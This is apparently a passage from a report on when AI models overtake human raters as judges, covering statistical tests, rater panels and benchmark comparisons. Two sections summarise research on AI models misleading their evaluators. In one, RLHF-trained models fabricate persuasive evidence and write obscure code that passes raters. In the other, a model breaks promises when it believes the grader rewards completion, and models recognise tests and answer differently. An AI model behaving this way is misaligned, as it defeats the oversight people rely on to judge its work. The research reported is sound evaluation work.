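Suppose that on some pairs the longer answer is worse, but 60% of raters prefer it. A single label on such a pair is wrong 60% of the time, and the majority vote of 101 raters is wrong about 98% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain.

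Average accuracy can hide a bias that affects only some pairs. Raters who are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of pairs and 40% of the time on the rest have an average accuracy of 72%. A developer using the formula would then buy about five times as many labels as it would need from perfect raters. The extra labels would work for most pairs, but on the remaining fifth the reward model would learn the raters' mistake more thoroughly. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately wherever it suspects a bias, for instance on pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more flattering.

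A standard formula estimates how much independent evidence a panel provides:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of the items, and a simple majority vote was right on 72.0%.

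AI judges can be more accurate without being more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from different companies averaged 92% accuracy on one test but together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. A developer that checks its raters against several AI judges may therefore be getting little more than one opinion.

Kohli also roughly estimated that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That is probably too high here, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A mistake that most people make therefore did not count as a mistake.

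### When training makes raters less accurate

Training a model on raters' verdicts rewards it for exploiting any weaknesses the raters share. Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes raters less accurate, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers trained the models with rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which.

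For the questions, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The researchers checked the readers' judgments against those of people who had no time limit, and the students' judgments against a much larger set of tests.

| Task and training reward | Rater errors before | Rater errors after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
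|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests raters thought to try. The models barely improved at either task, so the loss of rating accuracy did not come from their work becoming better than the raters' own. Reduced effort does not explain it either, since the raters spent at least as long on the later outputs.

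On programming, the raters' accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3%. If their errors had been random, this drop would have raised the number of labels needed from 7 times to about 135 times the number perfect raters would need. On questions with the task-specific reward model, accuracy fell to 41.5%, which is worse than guessing, so extra labels would have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

These results come from small 2023 models, and later work casts doubt on how the researchers trained them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code. In the question task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The code also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable for the model in training, and it cut off about a third of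 the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied full passages and used a newer language model. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information because human evaluators work with limited information too. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper never mentions this. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people.

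The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy raters would lose under well-run training. But the raters' errors were real, and they show that a badly informed reward can make people worse at judging a model even when the model has learned almost nothing about the task. So a fall in rater accuracy does not prove that the model has overtaken its raters.

More recent work suggests that the pressure to please a judge can grow during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, an automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted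 honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task in which they could keep a promise or break it to finish the work.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty thus depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. Across 14 coding tests, models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership on neutral matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

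The grader in these experiments was a program, so whether models adapt to human raters in the same way is untested. If they do, measuring rater accuracy will become harder. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test and chose their answers accordingly. Such a model could give plain, honest answers on the items a developer uses to score raters, and more persuasive ones elsewhere. The safest test items are therefore ordinary outputs from the current model, which the developer picks at random and has experts check afterwards. The developer needs a new set after each round of training, because the raters' accuracy on one version of the model may not carry over to the next.

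## Testing whether the model now judges better than the raters

Whether a rater accuracy of 75% is a reason to keep the raters or replace them depends on how well the model does the same job. To test whether the judgement crossover has come, a developer has the model pick the better output in the same pairs the raters judged. The comparison is most convincing when the developer already knows which output in each pair is better.

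### Scoring rater and model on the same items

Suppose the bicycle company has 400 pairs of repair instructions, and its workshop has recorded which set in each pair works better. A rater and the model each judge all 400 pairs without seeing the other's verdicts.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right | 260 | 40 |
| Rater wrong | 70 | 30 |

The rater is right on 300 pairs (75%) and the model on 330 (82.5%). The 290 pairs that both got right or both got wrong favour neither. The comparison therefore depends on the other 110, of which the model won 70 and the rater 40. If the two were equally accurate, each would win about 55. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, measures how far the split is from even:

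statistic = (only model right − only rater right)² / (only model right + only rater right) = (70 − 40)² / 110 ≈ 8.2

If the two judges were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 5% of the time and reach 8.2 about 0.4% of the time. The model is therefore very probably more accurate than this rater on this kind of pair, though its true lead could be from about 2 to 13 points.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow the same calculation. Lay raters and AI models answered 3,957 questions, some about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, which gives a McNemar statistic of about 11. For Google's Gemini, the corresponding figures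 were 13.2% and 14.2%, which give a statistic of about 1.4. The raters had therefore probably fallen behind Sonnet, but not clearly behind Gemini. Both statistics are a little too high, because some questions shared source material and McNemar's test assumes that questions are independent.

### Settling disagreements when nobody knows the answers

When one of two options is better and the rater and model disagree, exactly one of them is right. A developer without known answers can therefore ask a third party to settle only the disagreements. The bicycle company would need verdicts on 110 pairs instead of 400, and McNemar's test would give the same result. But the company would not learn how accurate either judge is, because the 30 pairs that both got wrong would look just like the 260 that both got right.

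Wei and colleagues used this approach in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their automatic fact-checker splits a long answer into single claims and looks each one up with a search engine. It agreed with crowd workers' labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, picked at random, and found the fact-checker right on 76 and the crowd workers right on 19. Both were wrong on the other five, which was possible because there were three labels. If those 100 were typical, the fact-checker was more accurate overall by about 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.19), or 16 percentage points.

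That lead is large enough to allow for a good deal of error, but the comparison favoured the fact-checker. The people who settled the disagreements had built the fact-checker, and they searched the whole internet, while the crowd workers had relied on Wikipedia. A developer should have disagreements settled by someone who has no stake in the result and doesn't know which verdict came from the model.

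The third party also has to be good at the task. Suppose the bicycle company asks an expert who judges 80% of the disagreements correctly and makes random errors on the rest. The expert would side with the model on about 64 pairs and with the rater on 46, instead of 70 and 40. The statistic would fall from 8.2 to about 2.9, and the company could no longer rule out chance.

### The alternative annotator test

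Some developers have neither known answers nor a better expert, only several raters who judged the same items. For them, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose checking whether the model matches the group as well as one of its own members does. The test has four steps:

1. At least three raters and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
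2. The developer leaves out one rater, say Ann, and compares both her verdict and the model's with those of the remaining raters. Whichever matches more of them wins the item, and a tie counts for both.
3. The developer works out M, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Ann, and H, the share on which Ann did at least as well as the model. A t-test then checks the null hypothesis that M ≤ H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper than a person.
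4. The developer repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The choice can change the result. Suppose that over 100 pairs Ann matches the others better on 20, the model does so on 15, and they tie on 65. H is then 85% and M is 80%, so Ann is slightly ahead. The model beats her with an ε of 0.2 but not with 0.1. A model can therefore pass even if it judges slightly worse than the people it replaces.

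The test assumes that the items are a fair sample of the work and that the raters' collective view is close to the truth. The second assumption is a serious problem for finding when a model overtakes its raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's verdict. A model that notices a flaw most raters miss will lose that item, so a model far ahead of its raters could fail.

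Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test for developers who have known answers. It uses those answers in place of the other raters' verdicts and sets ε to 0. This version guards against a misleading average. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats their average of 60 but only one of the three people.

Preference data often comes from many people who each judge a few pairs, so no group of raters has judged all the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this case. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures agreement among the three before and after. The model passes if it is clear that the replacement does not raise disagreement by more than 10%. In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate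 than the people and fewer than 5% of those less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the better models.

The test also worked on one real dataset with known answers, a collection of small photographs that people had labelled with 94% accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

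The test is harder to apply to preference data. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when agreement among people, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that. When agreement is under 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass. A pass on such data means little more than that the model agrees with people about as poorly as they agree with each other.

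### Whether the rater still adds anything

A model that judges better than its raters may still improve with their help, as chess engines did for a time. A developer can test whether raters still add anything by fixing a rule for combining their judgments with the model's, applying it to new items, and comparing the results with those of the model alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compared an AI fact-checker with crowd workers on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Carefully chosen raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict counted as its answer, and the share of usable runs that gave this verdict counted as its confidence. The crowd workers did their own research and gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

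The researchers kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the crowd workers' majority verdict on the other 280 sentences.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of crowd workers | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with crowd workers deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with crowd workers shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% | 84.5% |

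The AI was already better than people at judging, by 7 points overall, but people still added value. They corrected a net 30 or so sentences, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably larger than it would be on new sentences. When more practised raters later judged the same sentences without help, the same threshold gave 90.3%. This supports the finding about the raters but does not test the threshold on new sentences.

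Two later studies set their thresholds on separate items and found much smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay raters with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks ranging from reading long documents to spotting deception. On 952 test items, the model scored 68.9%, the raters' majority vote 49.9%, and the best combination of the two 69.3%. The raters were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were, and on the deception tasks it was no better a guide than chance.

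Shi and colleagues found a larger potential gain, with accuracy rising from 65.3% to 78.0% if someone could always tell whether to trust the raters or Sonnet. But they tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, and even when they picked the best rule for each in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better judge alone.

Figures like 78.0% overstate what people contribute, because some of their correct answers are lucky guesses. In the bicycle example, the model was wrong on 70 of the 400 pairs. The rater got 40 of those right, but someone tossing a coin would have got about 35. A perfect chooser would be right on all 40, plus the 330 the model got right, for a total of 370. So a developer should judge the raters by how much a workable rule for choosing between them and the model improves accuracy, rather than treat every item that only the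 rater got right as evidence of human skill.

Whether people still add value therefore depends on the rule for using their verdicts as well as on the people. The fact-checking rule worked because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy and people held up better than the AI on the sentences that were difficult for it. If a developer finds no gain from one rule, another may still work, but if several sensible rules fail, paying for the extra verdicts is hard to justify.

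### How many items a test needs

Suppose the bicycle company sends the rater the 80 pairs on which its model is least confident. The rater alone is right on 22 of those pairs, and the model alone on 12. Combined accuracy rises from 82.5% to 85%, but McNemar's statistic is (22 − 12)² / 34, or 2.9, so the gain could be due to chance.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for studies in which people vote between two models' outputs. It also suits McNemar's test, because each disagreement is a contest that either the rater or the model wins. If the better judge wins a share w of the disagreements, then:

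disagreements needed ≈ 2.63 / (w − 0.5)²

This number gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The table assumes that one judge is right and the other is wrong on a quarter of the items.

| True lead in accuracy | Share of disagreements the better judge wins | Disagreements needed | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70% | 66 | 260 |
| 7.5 points | 65% | 117 | 470 |
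| 5 points | 60% | 263 | 1,050 |
| 2.5 points | 55% | 1,050 | 4,200 |

Halving the model's lead over the raters quadruples the number of test items needed to detect it. A developer that tests a few hundred items will therefore usually detect that the model has overtaken the raters only after it is well ahead.

Lee suggests first estimating the difference with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one of Lee's examples, 50 pilot votes give a win rate of 56%, which calls for about 731 votes. But with only 50 votes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the pilot can rule out a very large difference but little else. It is safer to decide what lead would change the company's plans and collect enough items to detect that lead.

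Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as proof that two models are equal, and the same caution applies to results about raters. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the 0.4 points they observed, so it can't show whether the raters added a little or nothing.

Shared errors limit the value of extra votes here too. Lee calculates that if the correlation between votes were just 0.001, no number of votes would be enough to reliably detect a 55% win rate. Using many raters and many different prompts reduces this risk.

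Repeated testing raises the chance of wrongly concluding that the model judges better than its raters. If the two are equally accurate and the developer tests the model on new items every month, there is about a 26% chance that at least one test in a year will wrongly put the model ahead. A developer should confirm a first positive result on a second set of items before dismissing any raters.

### False crossovers

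A test can also give the wrong answer because of how the developer set it up, and adding more items won't correct that. The most awkward case is when the experts who wrote the reference answers have fallen behind the model. Suppose their answers are wrong on 10 of 100 pairs. A model that is right on all 100 will score 90%, while a rater who makes the same 10 mistakes and 5 others will score 95%, despite being right on only 85%. The test will then rank the rater above the model, even though the model already judges better.

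Rechecking the reference answers only where the model disagrees with them can introduce a new bias, because those corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. Experts should also recheck the items where the rater disagrees with the reference answer, and a random sample of the items where the model, the rater and the reference answer all agree.

Using another AI model to settle disagreements tends to make the model appear to overtake the raters before it has. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between those of people and a model. If an AI referee in the bicycle example shared the model's mistake on 20 of the 40 pairs that only the rater got right, the model's lead would grow from 70–40 to 90–20. The same problem arises when a model judges its own outputs, because it may overlook the errors it tends to make.

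An overall score can hide areas where people still judge better than models. Calderon and colleagues tested models on photographs of skin lesions, which students had scored for several features. Every model passed the test on colour features, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinic that looked only at the overall score might replace its raters on features they still judged better.

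Splitting the data finely can make chance differences look like real ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the raters' majority beat the model on only one of the eight datasets, a deception test, where the majority answered 50 of 60 items correctly (83.3%) and the model answered 49 (81.7%). A difference of one item is no evidence of a human advantage. A developer should choose the areas before seeing the results, collect enough items in each, and correct for running several tests.

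Raters may also do badly because of the conditions in which they work. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last as they gained practice, so the AI's lead shrank from 12.6 points to 5 even though the AI hadn't changed. A single test with beginners would have made that lead look more than twice as large as it was with practiced raters. In the first round, the majority vote scored 5.5 points more than the average individual. A model with 78% accuracy would have beaten the average individual in that round but not the panel, so a developer should test its model against individuals or a panel, depending on which produces its labels.

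Lay raters are also a poor substitute for experts in such a test. Xu and colleagues' raters scored 44% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against the model's 68%, which shows little about whether the model would outscore scientists. To check whether raters are held back by a lack of time or tools, a developer can give a random half of them more time or better sources. If that half's accuracy rises enough to close the gap, the model was ahead because of the raters' working conditions, not their ability. Shi and colleagues found, however, that large increases in the time raters took did not consistently make them more accurate.

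### Early warning signs

Full tests are expensive, so a developer needs less expensive ways to tell when one is due. None of these is enough on its own to justify replacing raters.

| Sign | What else could cause it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts side with the model in a growing share of disagreements | Experts who share the model's errors or prefer its style | Strong, if the experts are still better than both |
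| Raters do no better than guessing on items the model gets wrong | Items that are too hard for everyone | Strong sign that human added value is ending, but only where answers are known |
| Raters miss planted errors, or later outcomes contradict them | Rushed or badly briefed raters | Moderate, because the model may miss the same errors |
| The model improves on tasks with checkable answers while agreeing less with raters elsewhere | Changed tastes, or skill that does not carry over | Moderate, and a good reason to settle some disagreements |
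| The model passes the alternative annotator test | Weak raters, or a generous allowance for cost | Moderate evidence that it can replace a rater, but weak evidence that it judges better |
| The model's outputs are better than any the raters could produce | Judging and producing are different skills | Weak, because it shows only the production crossover |
| Raters agree less with one another | Outputs closer in quality, or unclear instructions | Weak |
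| Raters change their minds after seeing the model's verdict | Persuasion or deference | Very weak |

The last sign can mislead, because raters who seem to be admitting that the model is right may have been persuaded by a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong when answering alone, the raters' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. The researchers compared separate sets of ratings and did not run a controlled experiment, but Jain and colleagues found a similar drop when they showed raters the AI's reasoning along with its verdicts. A developer should therefore record each rater's own verdict before showing them the model's.

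## Where models have passed crowd workers and experts

Few published studies have a model and its raters judge the same items. Most compare the model's work with a professional's, which can show when models overtook professionals at producing work but not at judging it. So there is fairly good evidence that models now produce better work than many experts, but little on whether they also judge it better. Models more clearly outperform crowd workers as judges, at least in checking facts and scoring translations.

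### Professional work on GDPval

The broadest comparison with experts is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 well-paid and mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced in response. One task, shown on the researchers' 2026 poster, is to create an illustrated guide for staff at a private golf club in Hawaii on how to handle reservations.

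Experts in the same occupation compared models' work with the professional's on 220 of these tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Graders saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their choice. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. If every comparison took that long, testing one model would require about 3,600 hours of experts' time.

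Two graders who assessed the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit given when one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, nearly matched the professionals. OpenAI reported later scores in its announcement of GPT-5.4 and in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Date | Comparisons won or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
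| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Other companies' models were not far behind. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 stood at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

Counting ties as successes overstates a model's performance. A model that wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is level with the professionals, but its win-or-tie score is 60%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone. Ties are unlikely to explain the later results, though. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless at least 42% were ties. The production crossover on these tasks therefore probably came in late 2025. The 2026 poster, which describes blind grading by experts, supports this date, with several models above 50% and the best at roughly 74%.

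OpenAI also offers an automated grader for these tasks, so anyone comparing scores should check who did the grading.

The series appears to have stopped there. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives scores on a variant, GDPval-AA, in Elo points, which rank models against one another rather than against professionals. GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.5 by 254 points, an expected score of about 81% against it, so models kept improving after the comparisons with people ended. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra without giving any GDPval result.

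### What an expert's vote means once the model usually wins

The better a model gets, the less a developer can learn about it from expert votes. Suppose that every grader picks the better piece of work with the same probability p, that graders make their errors independently, and that nobody calls a tie. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p ≈ 0.82. A model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of the votes, because graders would fail to recognize the better work the rest of the time. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is already higher, but the comparison is rough because that score includes ties and graders agree more when one piece of work is obviously worse. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Even so, a score in the eighties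 may be near the maximum possible with such votes, so further improvement in the model might hardly raise it.

The votes that still go to the professional also become less trustworthy. Suppose a model's work is better on 90 of 100 tasks, and graders are right 82% of the time. The professional would get about 8 votes on the 10 tasks where the human work is better, and about 16 mistaken votes on the other 90. About two-thirds of the votes against the model would be errors, and a developer that trained on them would mostly teach the model its graders' mistakes. If a second, equally accurate expert rechecked each vote against the model, and the two experts' errors were independent, about 70% of the votes both confirmed would be correct, up from about one-third.

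Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were in comparisons where a grader had preferred a human professional's work. In 23% of ratings, the experts thought the model's work was better. About 29% of ratings called the work bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was that it was usable but weaker than the professional's. The rating options showed that an earlier grader had preferred the human work, which may have discouraged some experts from disagreeing. GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons, and the share of mistaken losses should be higher for a model that seldom loses.

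Votes also reflect both substance and presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall score and did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its formatting carefully and avoid wordiness, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, even though its professional knowledge hadn't changed. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts could sometimes have recognised the AI's work and let their views about AI affect their votes.

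None of these results show when models became better judges than human raters. GDPval's automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. The five-point gap in overall agreement might mean that the grader was a worse judge, or that it lacked habits the experts shared. Telling which would require an independent standard, such as whether an accountant's spreadsheet contained a costly mistake, but GDPval's results are based only on preferences.

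The professionals in GDPval are also easier to match than the many professionals who now use AI at work. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) collected a second set of answers to the 220 tasks from experts who used AI. GLM 5.2, one of the models tested, matched or beat these answers about half as often as it matched or beat those of experts working alone. The size of the difference is uncertain because an AI model judged the answers, and it agreed with human experts about which answer was better in only 23 of 32 comparisons. The result also doesn't show how much the people contributed, because the AI they used may have been better than GLM 5.2. It does show that a model can outperform a professional working without AI and still fall well short of the work professionals now produce with it.

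### Longer projects, software and research

GDPval prompts spell out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests models on longer and messier work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 was winning or tying almost half of its GDPval comparisons. GDPval alone would have made professionals seem much closer to being overtaken on this kind of work than they were.

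The gap has narrowed quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the previous version of Fable. Professionals still did better work on most projects, but Fable's score more than doubled in one version, so developers shouldn't assume this will last long.

Software shows why the choice of standard matters. A common test, SWE-bench, gives an agent a real fault in an open-source program and runs automated checks on its repair. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked maintainers of such programs to review repairs that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The repairs came from agents built between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had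 no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments as a human programmer would, so the figure may be much lower for current agents. Even so, the study shows that the maintainers applied standards the automated checks did not cover, so a developer that had replaced its reviewers with those checks would have accepted a lot of code the maintainers didn't want.

Research is even harder to check automatically, because a computer can verify a formal proof but someone has to judge whether a study's question and evidence are good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use per project and access to powerful processors. They reviewed the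 literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault without help.

The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small and weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

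AI reviewers noticed many of these faults. The agents had to submit their drafts to a separate copy of the model acting as a referee, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its final reports raised most of the human reviewers' main criticisms, including that one agent had picked its test cases by hand. But it mixed these with many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as equally important. They needed to rethink the study but mostly added caveats.

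This suggests that a model, like a person, may recognise poor research before it can produce good research. But both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Testing whether AI referees can match experts would require giving both a mixture of good and bad papers. The human reviews were also limited. There were only two, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way, so they might have been harsh on an unfamiliar approach. But they had spent months on the problem, and the faults they described were basic.

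### Answers to health questions

There is some evidence from medicine on how well models both produce and judge answers. For OpenAI's *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians to write scoring criteria for 5,000 health conversations. An answer might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose points for recommending an unsafe dose. A language model then checks which criteria the answer meets.

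The researchers also asked physicians to write answers. Physicians who worked without AI scored lower than the models. Others started from models' answers and tried to improve them. They improved the answers of models from around September 2024, but not those of models from April 2025. By this measure, the production crossover had happened by the April 2025 models.

The measure may put physicians at a disadvantage. It awards points for each useful item, which favours long answers, and doctors do not normally write replies to a chatbot's users. A short answer that a frightened patient will act on might be better than a complete one, but it would score lower.

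Arora and colleagues also compared physicians with GPT-4.1, the model that did the scoring, on whether answers met specific criteria. In five of the seven areas tested, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' verdicts more than the average physician did. Like the alternative annotator test, this comparison measures agreement with human raters, not what happened to patients. It also covers a narrow kind of judgement, because physicians had already decided what a good answer should contain and the model only had to check whether the content was there. The model did not have to choose the criteria, which is what the three psychiatrists disagreed about when considering how a chatbot should describe its limits.

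### Where crowd workers and experts disagree

Whether a model has overtaken people can depend on who does the rating. Machine translation researchers learned this early because they relied for years on crowd workers to rank systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess leading systems from a 2020 competition. The translators read each sentence in the context of its document, marked every error and rated its severity. A major error usually counted five times as much as a minor one.

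The professionals ranked the systems very differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, a preference that was less clear in the crowd workers' ratings. Someone relying on the crowd ratings could therefore have concluded that machines had overtaken human translators, when professionals would have disagreed.

The study also found that some automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, matched the professionals' rankings better than the crowd workers did. The judgement crossover for crowd workers in translation had therefore come by 2021, although professionals still considered human translation better. These metrics were separate from the systems that wrote the translations, but that makes no difference to someone deciding whether to keep paying crowd workers, since the metrics could do their job.

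Researchers have since compared models with more skilled raters. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) added human evaluators to the rankings used to compare automatic translation metrics. The best metrics often ranked level with the human evaluators or above them. The researchers warn against concluding that metrics have reached human parity. The rankings measured agreement with another set of human annotations, and developers train many leading metrics on similar annotations, so a metric can rank highly by reproducing annotators' shared habits.

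By 2024, a model had passed crowd workers at fact-checking, but in Google DeepMind's 2025 study, crowd workers still improved on the AI's verdicts when it was least confident.

Creative writing has no errors to count, and the raters' expertise matters at least as much. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. A group of 159 readers, some of them expert writers, compared the passages without knowing who had written which.

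When the models worked only from instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, experts favoured the AI's passages, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and a smaller one for quality. Lay readers' preferences also shifted towards the AI's passages.

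A developer that had asked only lay readers about the first set of passages would have concluded that the models were roughly as good as trained writers, even though experts still saw a large difference. Lay readers' preference data would therefore have stopped being useful for improving the prose before expert data did. Extra training on suitable books then removed the experts' preference for human writing, without a new generation of models. But the passages were short and imitated existing authors, so the study does not show that a model can plan a good novel or develop its own style.

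It also cannot show who judges writing better. Readers' enjoyment and experts' approval are both possible standards, and they favored different winners in the first comparison. A thriller publisher might reasonably choose the lay readers. Once a developer has chosen a standard, it can test whether a model predicts judgments by that standard better than its raters do, but a model cannot be more accurate than the raters about which standard to choose.

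### A dated record of crossovers

The dates in the table show when a study found a crossover, which may have happened earlier. An empty cell means none of this evidence settles the question.

| Domain | Rater level | Production crossover | Judgement crossover | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Crowd workers | | By 2024 | Fairly strong, though crowd workers still added something in 2025 |
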